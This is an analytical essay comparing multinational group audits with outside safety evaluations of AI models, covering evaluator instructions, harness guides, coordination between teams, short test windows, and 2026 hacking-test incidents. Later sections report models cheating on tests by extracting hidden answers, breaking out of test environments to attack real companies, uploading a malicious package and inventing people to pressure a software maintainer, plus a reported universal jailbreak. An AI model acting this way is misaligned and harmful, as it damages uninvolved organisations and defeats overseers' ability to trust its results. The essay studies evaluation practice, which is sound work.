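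If a lead auditor sets a limit of €1 million, for instance, and the local office uses €4 million instead, the office could find an error of €3 million and let it pass. A lead auditor who didn't know of the change would assume the accounts contained no such error. An AI evaluator would create a similar problem if it made 25 attempts instead of the prescribed 100 because the model was slow, and reported only the percentage that succeeded.

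The Canadian office can hardly have misread a number. It disagreed with the limit or found it too expensive, and was independent enough to choose another. Explaining the purpose more fully might have persuaded the office to keep to the limit, but it might also have strengthened its belief that its own limit served the purpose well enough.

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Even the obedient auditors in Zhu and Phang's interviews described taking shortcuts when an instruction was costly or didn't suit the local business, and lead auditors in other research routinely find fault with the work they get back. An auditor can add nothing to a list of tests and still do less than it requires. The field study describes only one such case, from more than twenty years ago, so it can't show how common they are.

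A reminder about the group audit can also make testing plans worse. Zhu and Phang report that Asare, Brenk and Majoor (2020) tested a prompt to take the lead auditor's perspective. It made testing plans more effective when the component auditor came from outside the lead firm's network and less effective when the component auditor belonged to it. Yet the auditors in Zhu and Phang's experiments imagined working for an affiliated firm, and the prompt about their own duty helped them. Perhaps taking the lead firm's view makes affiliated auditors too confident that the lead firm will handle any problems, while thinking about their own duty does not. Testing both prompts on the same auditors would check this guess.

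It would be safer to ask outside AI evaluators what a regulator or a member of the public would need to know before relying on their result. The audit result might seem to favour asking them to take the perspective of whoever draws the overall conclusion, since they don't belong to the developer's organisation and so resemble unaffiliated auditors. But for AI models, the developer usually draws that conclusion, and it wants to release the product.

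### The guides that developers give evaluators

AI developers also give outside evaluators written advice on how to run a model. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it a "Codex harness setup guide for third-party assessors". Unlike a lead auditor's instructions, such a guide comes from the company whose product is being tested, but the evaluator still has to interpret it and decide how far to follow it.

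OpenAI has published its general advice. In OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the company tells evaluators to start from the claim that they want to test:

- To claim that a model has some capability, they should use the strongest credible set-up, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably choose.
- To claim that one model outperforms another, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for both.
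- To claim that safeguards are sufficient, they should make the strongest credible attack that the assumed attacker could mount.

OpenAI also asks evaluators of capabilities to run at least a baseline test in Codex, which it calls a "common floor".

This advice can prevent weak tests, because a developer knows things about its model that an outsider may not have time to discover. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the harness condensed earlier work and kept the relevant parts available. An evaluator whose harness lacked this feature would have underestimated the model. The choice of harness can change a score greatly. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one benchmark with the benchmark developer's harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

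The playbook still leaves several decisions to the evaluator, including who counts as a capable user. This user could be a student with a subscription or a criminal group with months to work, and each would justify a different budget. OpenAI asks evaluators to explain why their set-up is a credible proxy for the capability they claim to measure, so readers can at least see which user they assumed.

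Evaluators must also decide how to treat runs in which a model cheats. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in METR's tests, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of about 11 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving out the affected runs gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not regard any of these estimates as a robust measurement. OpenAI's playbook recommends that evaluators explain such adjustments, but it sets no rule for making them.

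Evaluators' own guides can be just as open. Guidance from METR (2024) covers spurious failures, which don't reflect a real limit of the model. It allows the tester to fix the fault and run the task again, patch over it and continue, or count the run as a success. If a model completes 8 of 20 tasks and a broken connection stops it on 4 others, counting those 4 as successes gives a score of 60%. Running them again could give anything from 40% to 60%. Two testers following the same guide could therefore publish different scores.

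METR was more specific about when to stop improving the set-up. Testers should first deal with all spurious failures. They can then stop once they have addressed either every major type of failure, or the five most common causes if new types keep appearing. A rule like this gives a tester with a deadline less room to stop as soon as the score looks acceptable.

Alignment evaluations are harder to write instructions for, and OpenAI says in a footnote that its playbook doesn't try to resolve how outsiders should run them. In a capability test, the evaluator wants the model's best performance. If an evaluator pushes just as hard for bad behaviour, the result may reflect the pushing more than the model. Small changes in wording may also matter. METR believes that the prompts in a harness and the exact wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats. In AISI's tests of Astra, attacks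 on outside software almost disappeared once the rules prohibited internet use more explicitly.

### How a guide can narrow an independent test

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, cites methodological independence as one reason for outside assessments. If all evaluators used only the developer's harness, they would share its faults, and their agreement would be weaker evidence.

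A developer's harness isn't always the strongest, either. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares two developers' coding agents with METR's general-purpose harnesses. METR resampled its results many times to see how often each harness came out ahead. With Anthropic's Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple harness in 50.7% of the samples. With OpenAI's GPT-5, Codex beat METR's harness in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

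The logs show some possible reasons. People usually work alongside Codex, and GPT-5 sometimes ended a test run in it by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. METR also found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and it corrected those scores. METR describes its adaptation of both agents as rough, and the models are old, so the result may not hold for Astra. The result does support OpenAI's use of the word "floor". A run in the developer's harness is a sensible minimum, but an evaluator who runs only that may miss a stronger performance.

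Whether evaluators go beyond the baseline probably depends on who they are. METR had OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.6 Sol and still reported cheating rates from its own harness. A contractor with a fixed fee and three days of access might do only the baseline, as Zhu and Phang's theory would predict. No study has yet examined this in AI evaluators.

A guide can also affect a conclusion in a way that is harder for readers to see. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, it relied partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation. If a developer is wrong about how to get the best performance from its model, an evaluator who follows its advice will get a score that is too low and may have no reason to doubt it. METR disclosed that it had relied on OpenAI, so readers can allow for the risk.

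AISI made good use of a developer's material when it tested GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI supplied a set of malicious requests about hacking. AISI's experts used Codex to build their own harness, which inserted the same bypass into each conversation and kept it active from turn to turn. They found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern of attack that worked across the requests. Because the attack succeeded, it hardly mattered that OpenAI had chosen the requests. If it had failed, the result would have applied only to those requests, and AISI would have needed to test its own requests to draw a broader conclusion.

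### A sample instruction and two readings of it

Suppose a developer sends the following instruction to two evaluators, a contractor and a research group.

> Test whether the model can take over a company network. Use the recommended set-up and report the success rate.

The contractor installs the developer's harness and runs the model 20 times on a practice network, each time with the default limit of 10 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). In two runs the model finds a file of answers left on the network, so the contractor discards both and runs replacements. The contractor reports a success rate of 0%.

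The research group pays more attention to the word "can". It treats the recommended set-up as a starting point, adds tools and better memory, and raises the token limit to 100 million. After two weeks the model has taken over the network in 3 of 60 attempts, and the group reports a success rate of 5%.

Both followed the instruction. The contractor measured what the model does in an ordinary set-up, which would help in comparing it with an older model. The research group measured what a determined attacker might achieve. The developer receives two percentages with the same label and could easily publish the lower one. Even as a measure of the ordinary set-up, the contractor's zero is weak evidence, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row.

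A fuller instruction could prevent most of this confusion. In the version below, a lead evaluator plans the assessment on the developer's behalf.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The developer will use your result to decide whether to release the model without further protection against hacking. Missing a real ability would do more harm than a false alarm. |
| Claim | Look for evidence for and against this claim: "Within the budget below, a skilled attacker could use the model to take over a company network that nobody is actively defending." A takeover means administrator control of the network's central server. |
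| Model version | Test the release candidate named in the attached file, in its helpful-only form and at maximum reasoning effort. Record the version with every run. The developer will tell you within a day if it changes the model. |
| Budget | Make 20 attempts in the developer's harness with 10 million tokens each. Then make up to 60 attempts, with up to 100 million tokens each, in the strongest set-up you can build. |
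| Stopping rule | Complete all 20 baseline attempts. In the second stage, stop after 60 attempts or three confirmed takeovers, whichever comes first. If the model was still improving at the limit, call the result a lower bound. |
| Changes | If you need to depart from these instructions, tell the lead evaluator first and give your reason. List every change in your report. |
| Surprises | Tell the lead evaluator within a day about anything that could change how a reader understands the result, even if nobody asked about it. Examples are cheating, refusals, faults in the test, attempts to reach outside systems, and signs that the model recognises the test. Keep the affected runs in the report. |

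The opening statement of purpose gives the evaluator a reason to look beyond the listed steps. Some government institutes give similar advice. AISI summarises a Canadian paper that recommends stating an evaluation's intent clearly and a French paper that recommends first settling which decision the evaluation should inform.

The two budgets keep the contractor's and the research group's questions separate. The 20 baseline attempts allow a comparison with earlier models, and the later attempts test what a stronger attacker could do. A larger budget can substantially improve performance. When AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens in tests on a practice network, performance improved by up to 59%, according to OpenAI, and was still rising at the highest limit. More attempts also help, because a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has only about a 5% chance of failing 60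 in a row.

Stopping after three takeovers saves money but tends to make the success rate look too high, because the last attempt is always a success. The evaluator should report the success rate, the number of attempts and the cost. OpenAI recommends also giving the expected cost per success where possible. If each attempt cost $500 and 3 of 60 succeeded, a takeover would cost $10,000 on average, which many criminals could afford.

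The rule on changes responds to the case of the Canadian office. It lets evaluators with better local knowledge depart from a bad instruction, as long as the lead evaluator learns of the change before relying on the result.

Even the fuller version leaves room for disagreement. Graders might differ on whether the model took over the network if it controlled the central server for a few seconds and then lost the connection. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) report that human and automated graders can reach inconsistent results because they judge a task and its context differently. A few worked examples of borderline cases would help if the graders agree on them before testing starts.

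Stating the purpose also carries risks. A contractor that knows a release depends on its result, and hopes for more work from the developer, may feel pressure to find nothing. The instruction asks for evidence on both sides of the claim, but that doesn't remove the contractor's financial interest. The evaluator should also keep the statement of purpose out of the model's prompt. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo let GPT-5.5 understand that high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the control version.

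Nobody has tested whether an instruction like this changes what AI evaluators do. Researchers could give similar teams the same model and the same practice network with known weaknesses, but give some teams the short instruction and others the full one. Counting the weaknesses each team found would avoid the main limitation of the audit experiments, which counted only what the auditors planned to do.

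## What makes coordination between separate teams fail

Better instructions can't remove every problem between separate teams, because each team also has to guess what the others will do. In organisation theory, two teams are interdependent when at least one of them is judged on their combined result. A lead auditor signs one opinion on a whole corporate group, so which tests it should run depends on what the component auditors will do.

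When a carmaker's Brazilian subsidiary sells engines to its German one, nobody checks the price if each team expects the other to do it. Theorists call teams' ability to foresee each other's actions reciprocal predictability. Without it, work arrives late, teams misunderstand each other, and the pieces don't fit together.

An organisation can make its teams less interdependent by judging each on its own output, or by having them work one after the other. Audit standards rule out both options for lead and component auditors. AI evaluators are mostly judged on their own output, since each reports its own findings and nobody holds Apollo accountable for OpenAI's overall conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. They therefore have less to coordinate than auditors do. But someone still has to combine the findings, and may only then discover a mismatch that the evaluators could have avoided.

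### Three remedies

Management research offers three ways to make interdependent teams more predictable to each other:

- **Shared knowledge and experience.** Teams that know the same rules and have worked together before can anticipate each other without discussing every step. Researchers call this tacit coordination.
- **Work scripted in advance.** The lead team sets out everyone's tasks and the timing of their contacts, so that each team can work without consulting the others. The technical term is modularisation.
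- **Continuing communication.** The teams keep each other informed through meetings, calls, visits and shared software as the work goes on.

Most of the earlier evidence for these remedies came from student teams and routine office work. Scripting suits mortgage processing because people understand every stage beforehand. But auditors change their plans as they learn more, and component auditors belong to separate firms that may resent a script or adapt it. Downey and Bedard (2019) therefore tested the remedies on real group audits.

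### The audits that went badly

The researchers sent questionnaires to experienced managers from the four largest audit networks who had worked for the lead auditor on audits of US-based companies. One version asked them to choose an audit with significant coordination problems, and the other an audit in which any such problems mattered little. Each manager described the work of one component auditor. The final sample contained 74 audits of the first kind and 73 of the second. Most had taken place within the previous year, and the managers could consult their files.

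The most common complaint about the challenging audits was late completion of work, which occurred in 58.1% of them. Trouble getting clear documentation or settling open points occurred in 52.7%, as did trouble communicating the audit strategy or updates to it. In 41.9%, warnings of exceptions or other significant matters came late. In 31.1%, the component auditors' work did not always follow instructions. Only 12.2% involved different assessments of risk.

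The managers picked these problems from a list that left out sudden staff changes and disputes over fees, so the percentages can't show how often those two caused trouble.

### What went with fewer problems

Downey and Bedard compared the two groups of audits statistically, controlling for industry and changes to the audit plan. Challenging audits more often had large public clients and complex structures. A complex structure had many components and a component auditor who also had to audit the subsidiary's own accounts under local law.

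Across all the audits, the only remedy associated with fewer problems was an experienced, stable and knowledgeable component team. The component team's manager had worked on the client for an average of 8.6 years in audits without serious problems, compared with 7.4 years in challenging ones. No new staff had joined 75.3% of the teams in the first group, compared with 54.1% in the second. Visits by the lead auditor seemed to make no difference, since about 58% of the audits in each group had one.

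How much each remedy helped also depended on the kind of audit. The table shows the probability that an audit belonged to the challenging group, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model. "Low" and "high" mean that use of the remedy was one standard deviation below or above average.

| Kind of audit | Remedy | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large public client | Experience in the component team | 0.76 | 0.33 |
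| Large public client | Staff from the US firm in the component team | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Complex structure | Scripted work | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Simple structure | Scripted work | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Complex structure | Component auditors in planning meetings | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Simple structure | Component auditors in planning meetings | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| High language and cultural barriers | Electronic tools | 0.61 | 0.44 |
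| Low language and cultural barriers | Electronic tools | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The researchers collected almost equal numbers of good and bad cases, so the baseline is 0.5 and these figures are not the odds that an ordinary audit will go badly. The drop from 0.76 to 0.33 is still large. Among smaller clients, the component team's experience made no difference. Knowledge of US rules and of the client's industry helped for clients of any size, while the benefit of stable staffing shrank as clients got larger.

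A manager who remembers an audit as a struggle may also remember the other team as less knowledgeable than it was. Years of service and the arrival of new staff are harder to misremember, so the results based on them are more convincing. All the component auditors belonged to the same network as the lead auditor, and none of the audits was the first for that client, so the study offers little evidence about teams with no prior connection.

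Another limitation is that Downey and Bedard measured how hard an audit was to coordinate, but not how many errors it missed. A component auditor who asks no questions and reports no exceptions could make an audit seem easy to coordinate and still do poor work.

### Why scripts had mixed results

Scripting was associated with much less trouble in complex structures and with more trouble in simple ones. Heavily scripted audits had roughly even odds of trouble in both. The difference comes from audits with little scripting, which usually went well in simple structures and badly in complex ones. A lead auditor with twenty component teams can't settle everything by conversation. One with two teams can call them, and a detailed script may get in the way of conversations that would have worked better.

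Alternatively, lead auditors may write more detailed scripts when they already doubt the component team, in which case the scripts would occur alongside the trouble without causing it. Downey and Bedard found only weak correlations between the type of client and the remedies used, but those correlations would not capture a manager's private doubts about a team.

Scripting did not help with large public clients, and the researchers warn that it could be counterproductive. They note that lead auditors like scripts partly because scripts document what the component auditors were told to do. A script provides that record even if it does not improve the audit.

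The finding on complex structures is also statistically fragile. The researchers tested 27 combinations of remedy and audit type, so chance alone could produce one or two results this strong. They also used a one-sided test, which can detect only the expected benefit. A two-sided test would put the result just outside the usual 5% threshold.

Communication also has a mixed record in the table, but the model did not include the kind that managers praised most. In their written answers, managers mentioned frequent, spontaneous and free exchange 29 times, always about audits that had gone well. The questionnaire had also asked about this, but the answers did not fit the researchers' statistical groupings, so the model covered meetings, tools and visits but not how freely people talked. Free talk may be a result of an easy audit as well as a cause.

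Managers mentioned communication 157 times and the component team's knowledge or stability 59 times, though the team's qualities predicted the outcome better. Downey and Bedard connect this with people's tendency to credit success to their own actions. A lead auditor controls the meetings but has little say over who works on the component team.

### The component auditors' side

*Improving the quality of group auditing* (Wood, 2019) summarises a survey of 111 experienced component auditors in Australia, the Netherlands and India, who gave a different explanation for inexperienced teams. They said that lead auditors often gave them little guidance on staffing, so their firms tended to choose people who were available over people with the right experience. Late instructions could make this worse.

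If they are right, a lead auditor may end up with the inexperienced team it later complains about because of its own delay. The remedy that helped most in Downey and Bedard's study would then depend partly on the lead auditor planning early, even though scripts and meetings showed no overall benefit by themselves.

Fewer than half of the component auditors received any review comments from the lead auditor. The others may have done excellent work, but they could not tell whether anyone had read it, and they had no feedback to use the following year. The component auditors also complained of low budgets, which the managers had not listed as a problem.

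Both sides valued spontaneous communication, and neither considered language or culture a large problem. But people may not notice a misunderstanding that later causes an error. Burke and colleagues looked at later corrections to accounts instead of asking auditors, and found more corrections where component auditors worked in countries where English proficiency was low.

The survey is weaker evidence than the number 111 suggests. Its organisers had trouble finding component auditors and got a smaller sample than they wanted. They warn against treating it as statistically representative, and for that reason published only an abbreviated report.

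### When an outside team improves the work

A lead auditor may still do better with other auditors than alone. *Concerted efforts* (2025) found that audit quality in multinational group audits in China was higher when component auditors took part. The gain grew with their share of the work and was greatest where the lead auditor was less proficient, less experienced or from a less international firm.

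*Concerted efforts* attributes its finding to comparative advantage. Component auditors had developed their skills in countries with strong institutions and mature capital markets, and some of the Chinese lead auditors lacked those skills. Comparative advantage may also explain why American studies have found the opposite. When an American lead auditor hires a firm in a country with weaker oversight, the component auditor may know the local business better but have less experience with the standards that the audit must meet.

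Lead auditors don't assign work to component auditors at random, so the effect on audit quality is hard to isolate. *Involvement of Component Auditors in Multinational Group Audits* (Carson, Simnett and colleagues, 2014) found in Australian data that the use of component auditors varied with the client's complexity and international reach, and with characteristics of the auditor. Any of these could explain a difference in quality.

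The Chinese result supports giving outsiders the AI testing that the developer is worst at. A company with few virologists probably gains more from SecureBio's questions than from another firm's coding tests, which its own engineers can already run well. The company gains less if the outside team has no time to use its skill.

### Short test windows

AI evaluators seem to lack much of what helped the auditors. They often have only days with a model, the model may change while they test it, and a newer one soon replaces it. If the audit results also apply to AI evaluation, evaluators will probably rely heavily on ready-made tests, leave some work unfinished, and do better with developers they already know. Nobody has tested these predictions directly, but accounts from evaluators and developers provide some relevant evidence.

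The table gives some published testing times from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The blogger miclchen collected them with the help of an AI model and spot-checked the results. Many evaluations have no published duration, so these times may not be typical.

| Model | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
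| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most severe risks and methods of evaluation, and all five fell short. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise found that outside access rarely began more than a few weeks before launch.

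According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), evaluators with three weeks or less can use basic methods to find obvious weaknesses, but they usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build a harness for the model or re-run tests that failed. Short windows therefore push evaluators towards scripted work, because they only have time to finish tests that were written well in advance.

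Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because ready-made tests weren't enough and it expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop. It had received one version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Giving no assessment was more useful to readers than a weak result would have been. But in a group audit where the lead auditor has sole responsibility, that auditor would have had to get the missing evidence some other way before signing.

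Longer access windows alone would not solve the problem. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity may delay its measurements or make it skip some releases. Even if the developer gives access early, an evaluator with too few people may have to staff a test with whoever is available, as the component auditors did.

### Changing versions

A script also becomes less useful when the thing it describes changes. In Downey and Bedard's study, significant changes to an audit's scope, approach or procedures were associated with more coordination problems. The closest equivalent in AI testing is when a new version of the model arrives partway through. Apollo received its second version of Opus 4.6 two days after the first, and SecureBio tested two versions of GPT-5.5 within eight days.

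Neither case proves that the change caused a problem. A later version is usually closer to the released model, so an evaluator may be glad to have it. But the evaluator must then spend time repeating earlier tests or explaining why the earlier results still hold. A change takes more work to handle when several evaluators are involved, because a developer comparing their findings has to know which version each one tested.

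### Repeated work with the same developer

The prediction about strangers doesn't fit some evaluators well. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 12 evaluations that METR carried out with developers between March 2023 and September 2026, nine of them on OpenAI models. METR and OpenAI clearly know each other, though the list doesn't show whether the same people did the work each time, which mattered in the audits.

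This experience seems to have saved METR time on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. After testing GPT-5, METR had concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks from automated AI research or from models spreading on their own. It could therefore focus its two weeks with the newer model on whether that model was such an increment, and concluded that it was. This shortcut works only while each model resembles the last. An audited carmaker changes little from year to year, and the component managers in the smoother audits had known their clients for more than eight years, longer than any evaluator has had with a frontier model.

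Even a good working relationship may not produce a good measurement. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a harness guide, the model's raw chain of thought, and updated answers to a questionnaire from an earlier project. It also told METR about incidents inside the company. METR therefore had part of each of the three remedies, but it still could not get a robust estimate of the model's time horizon because the model cheated on the tests, which better coordination would hardly have prevented.

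METR nevertheless concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Sharing this information made the conclusion possible but also made it more dependent on OpenAI. METR cautioned against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information.

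Communication can also be useful after testing. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave it a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Many component auditors are asked far fewer questions about their own work and would welcome more.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent projects that gave outside evaluators closer contact with a developer's staff and systems. In the first, one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Later, METR and the research organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident. They could not query the model involved or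 directly access relevant data on OpenAI's infrastructure, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

The tasks were too different to compare three weeks with six days fairly. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators who already know a developer's systems, and have agreed their access beforehand, could respond faster after an incident. Downey and Bedard's results support the point about familiarity, but in their study the useful knowledge belonged to component teams that already worked with the client, and visits from the lead auditor did not add to it.

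### A script shared by nine government bodies

The fullest account of separate AI evaluators working to one plan is *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). It reports a joint exercise by government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The institutes tested AI agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. They mainly wanted to improve evaluation methods, so they worked without the pressure of a product launch.

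For the hacking tests, the UK, the European Commission and Australia agreed on a baseline of 10 attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the same basic tools, and a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random a model's answers are). They then varied one setting at a time. In one set of tests they used a temperature of 1.0 instead, but they compared the results with a baseline that also used 1.0, and disclosed this in the report. The Canadian audit office also departed from its instructions when it quadrupled its limit on error, but the institutes' change did less harm because the comparison stayed fair and readers could see what had changed.

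Judgement was harder to standardise. For fraud and leaks, Singapore ran the main tests and sent the other institutes the results, with detailed guides for labelling the agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. The labellers still disagreed about whether some runs showed harm, and some gave a verdict on unclear cases that others marked as impossible to assess. One open question was whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's identity. The institutes dealt with such cases partly by discussing them during the work, and recommend agreeing on them earlier next time.

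Other failures came from mismatches between parts that depended on each other. The institutes translated 156 tasks and 132 software tools into each of eight languages. Sometimes a translator changed a name in a task but left the old name in the tool the task relied on, which occasionally made the tool fail. Each translation could be correct on its own, as could each audit of the engine sale. Some mismatches remained even though the institutes had discussed the translation rules at length and checked the work by hand.

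The exercise also offers some evidence that shared experience helps. After an earlier round, participants had complained that human labellers could see an AI judge's verdicts before giving their own. In the new round, Singapore kept the AI verdicts on a separate sheet, and the institutes used two AI judges instead of one. The institutes had learned from working together, though nobody measured whether this made the later round run more smoothly.

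The network has published three such exercises, dated November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, and the United States did not take part in the third. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (November 2026) found no later one. The institutes may have kept working together without publishing the results, but outsiders can't yet tell whether agreeing on the ambiguous cases beforehand reduces disagreement.

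## Security tests in 2026 that reached real outside systems

During hacking tests in 2026, AI models from several developers broke into the systems of real organisations that had no part in the tests. Most of these incidents happened in test environments built by Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-6 Astra. AISI had a similar incident in its own environment, which raises the question of how much the division of work contributed to the other incidents.

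Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve hidden information.

### Anthropic's four cases

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases, covering six runs, in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems.

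Irregular built the environments, and Anthropic used them in its regular testing before release. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the model could reach the internet. The prompt also did not limit where the model could look for the hidden information.

In the most damaging case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it within about an hour. An internal research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

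Anthropic began its search on Thursday 23 July and halted all its hacking tests the same day. It had found the three cases by Friday, and on Monday it notified Irregular and contacted the affected organisations. It could reach only two of them at first, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest case dated from April, so it had gone undetected for about three months.

Anthropic took longer to find a fourth case. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, it discovered that its search had missed a set of runs with internet access. In one of them, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

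### The UK AI Security Institute's case

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI left internet access on because real attackers have it, and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

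Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The runs were not fully independent, because later agents found and used public messages and accounts that one agent had left. These rates are therefore a rough comparison of the two models at best.

The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it also briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's authority on computer security, that day. Before publishing its account, AISI told GitHub, the platform that hosted the software project, and worked with it to notify the users the agent had contacted. AISI found no evidence of actual harm.

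### Meta's and Google's cases

Meta confirmed its case in early August. It said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Irregular called it exactly the same issue that Anthropic had disclosed. A letter from the Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) noted that Meta was still investigating.

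Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, during a test Irregular was running. The fictional target again shared its name with a real company. Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said the model had stopped each time it realised it had reached a real company, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

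The table compares the four organisations' cases. A blank cell means that no published statement answers the question.

| | Anthropic | AISI | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who built the environment | Irregular | AISI | Irregular | Irregular |
| Who ran the test | Anthropic | AISI | Irregular | Irregular |
| What the model was told | It was in a simulation with no internet access | To solve the exercise, with no explicit limits on what it did online | | To retrieve information from a fictional company's software |
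| Who was to check the network boundary | | AISI, which had chosen to leave the internet on | | |
| Who noticed the problem | Anthropic | AISI's security team | Irregular, which told Meta in late July | Irregular, which told Google in late July |
| Time until someone noticed | About three months for the earliest of the first three cases, seven for the fourth | Up to three days | | About two months |
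| Who told the affected parties | Anthropic | AISI, partly through GitHub | | Google says it made sure they knew |

### A wrong setting or a different plan

A faulty set-up clearly contributed to the cases in Irregular's environments. Anthropic believes none of its four cases would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Irregular also chose a company name that matched a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company normally checks for such matches but missed this one because the site was little known.

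The reason the internet was open is less clear. In its July account, Anthropic blamed both a "misconfiguration" and a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, but these are different problems. Both companies would have recognised a misconfiguration as a wrong setting, whereas a misunderstanding could mean that each company correctly carried out a different plan.

Some evidence suggests that the AI companies and Irregular had different plans for the tests. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, cites an unnamed source who said that they were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards, and that evaluations of this kind typically had internet access. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that OpenAI, which also had incidents in Irregular's tests, likewise blamed a misunderstanding. Irregular now plans a clearer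 process for agreeing each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers. It would have little need for this if someone had simply chosen the wrong setting.

However, Irregular says the access was unintentional, and Meta's statement mentions only a misconfiguration. The test plans would probably settle the question, but the companies have not published them.

On either account, nobody compared the prompt with the network before the tests began. Anthropic concedes that it and Irregular could both have checked every route to the internet beforehand, monitored the runs live, or read more of the records, but it doesn't say who was responsible for doing so. Under the international rule for group audits, the lead auditor would have been responsible for the check even if it had asked another firm to do it. Anthropic later took a similar position on the fixes, saying it was approaching them "as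 if the responsibility were ours alone".

Checking the connection beforehand would also have been much easier than finding the intrusions later. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation of thousands of runs. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. The logs of a hacking test are also full of suspicious activity even when the test stays within its limits.

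Irregular describes the disclosures as one issue that came from a single test scenario. This fits Google's case and Opus 4.7's attack, which both involved a matching company name, but not everything Anthropic reported. Anthropic's first three cases each came from a different scenario, and Mythos 5 uploaded its package because of a document it found in the exercise, not because of a real company's name. All of the cases involved an open network.

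### The models' disregard of the evidence

Anthropic at first judged its cases to be closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had been told they were offline. On 9 September it revised this judgement and called the behaviour misaligned. It identified biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

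The strongest evidence concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident, without the rest of the run. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified such signs as real in only about 1% of its actions.

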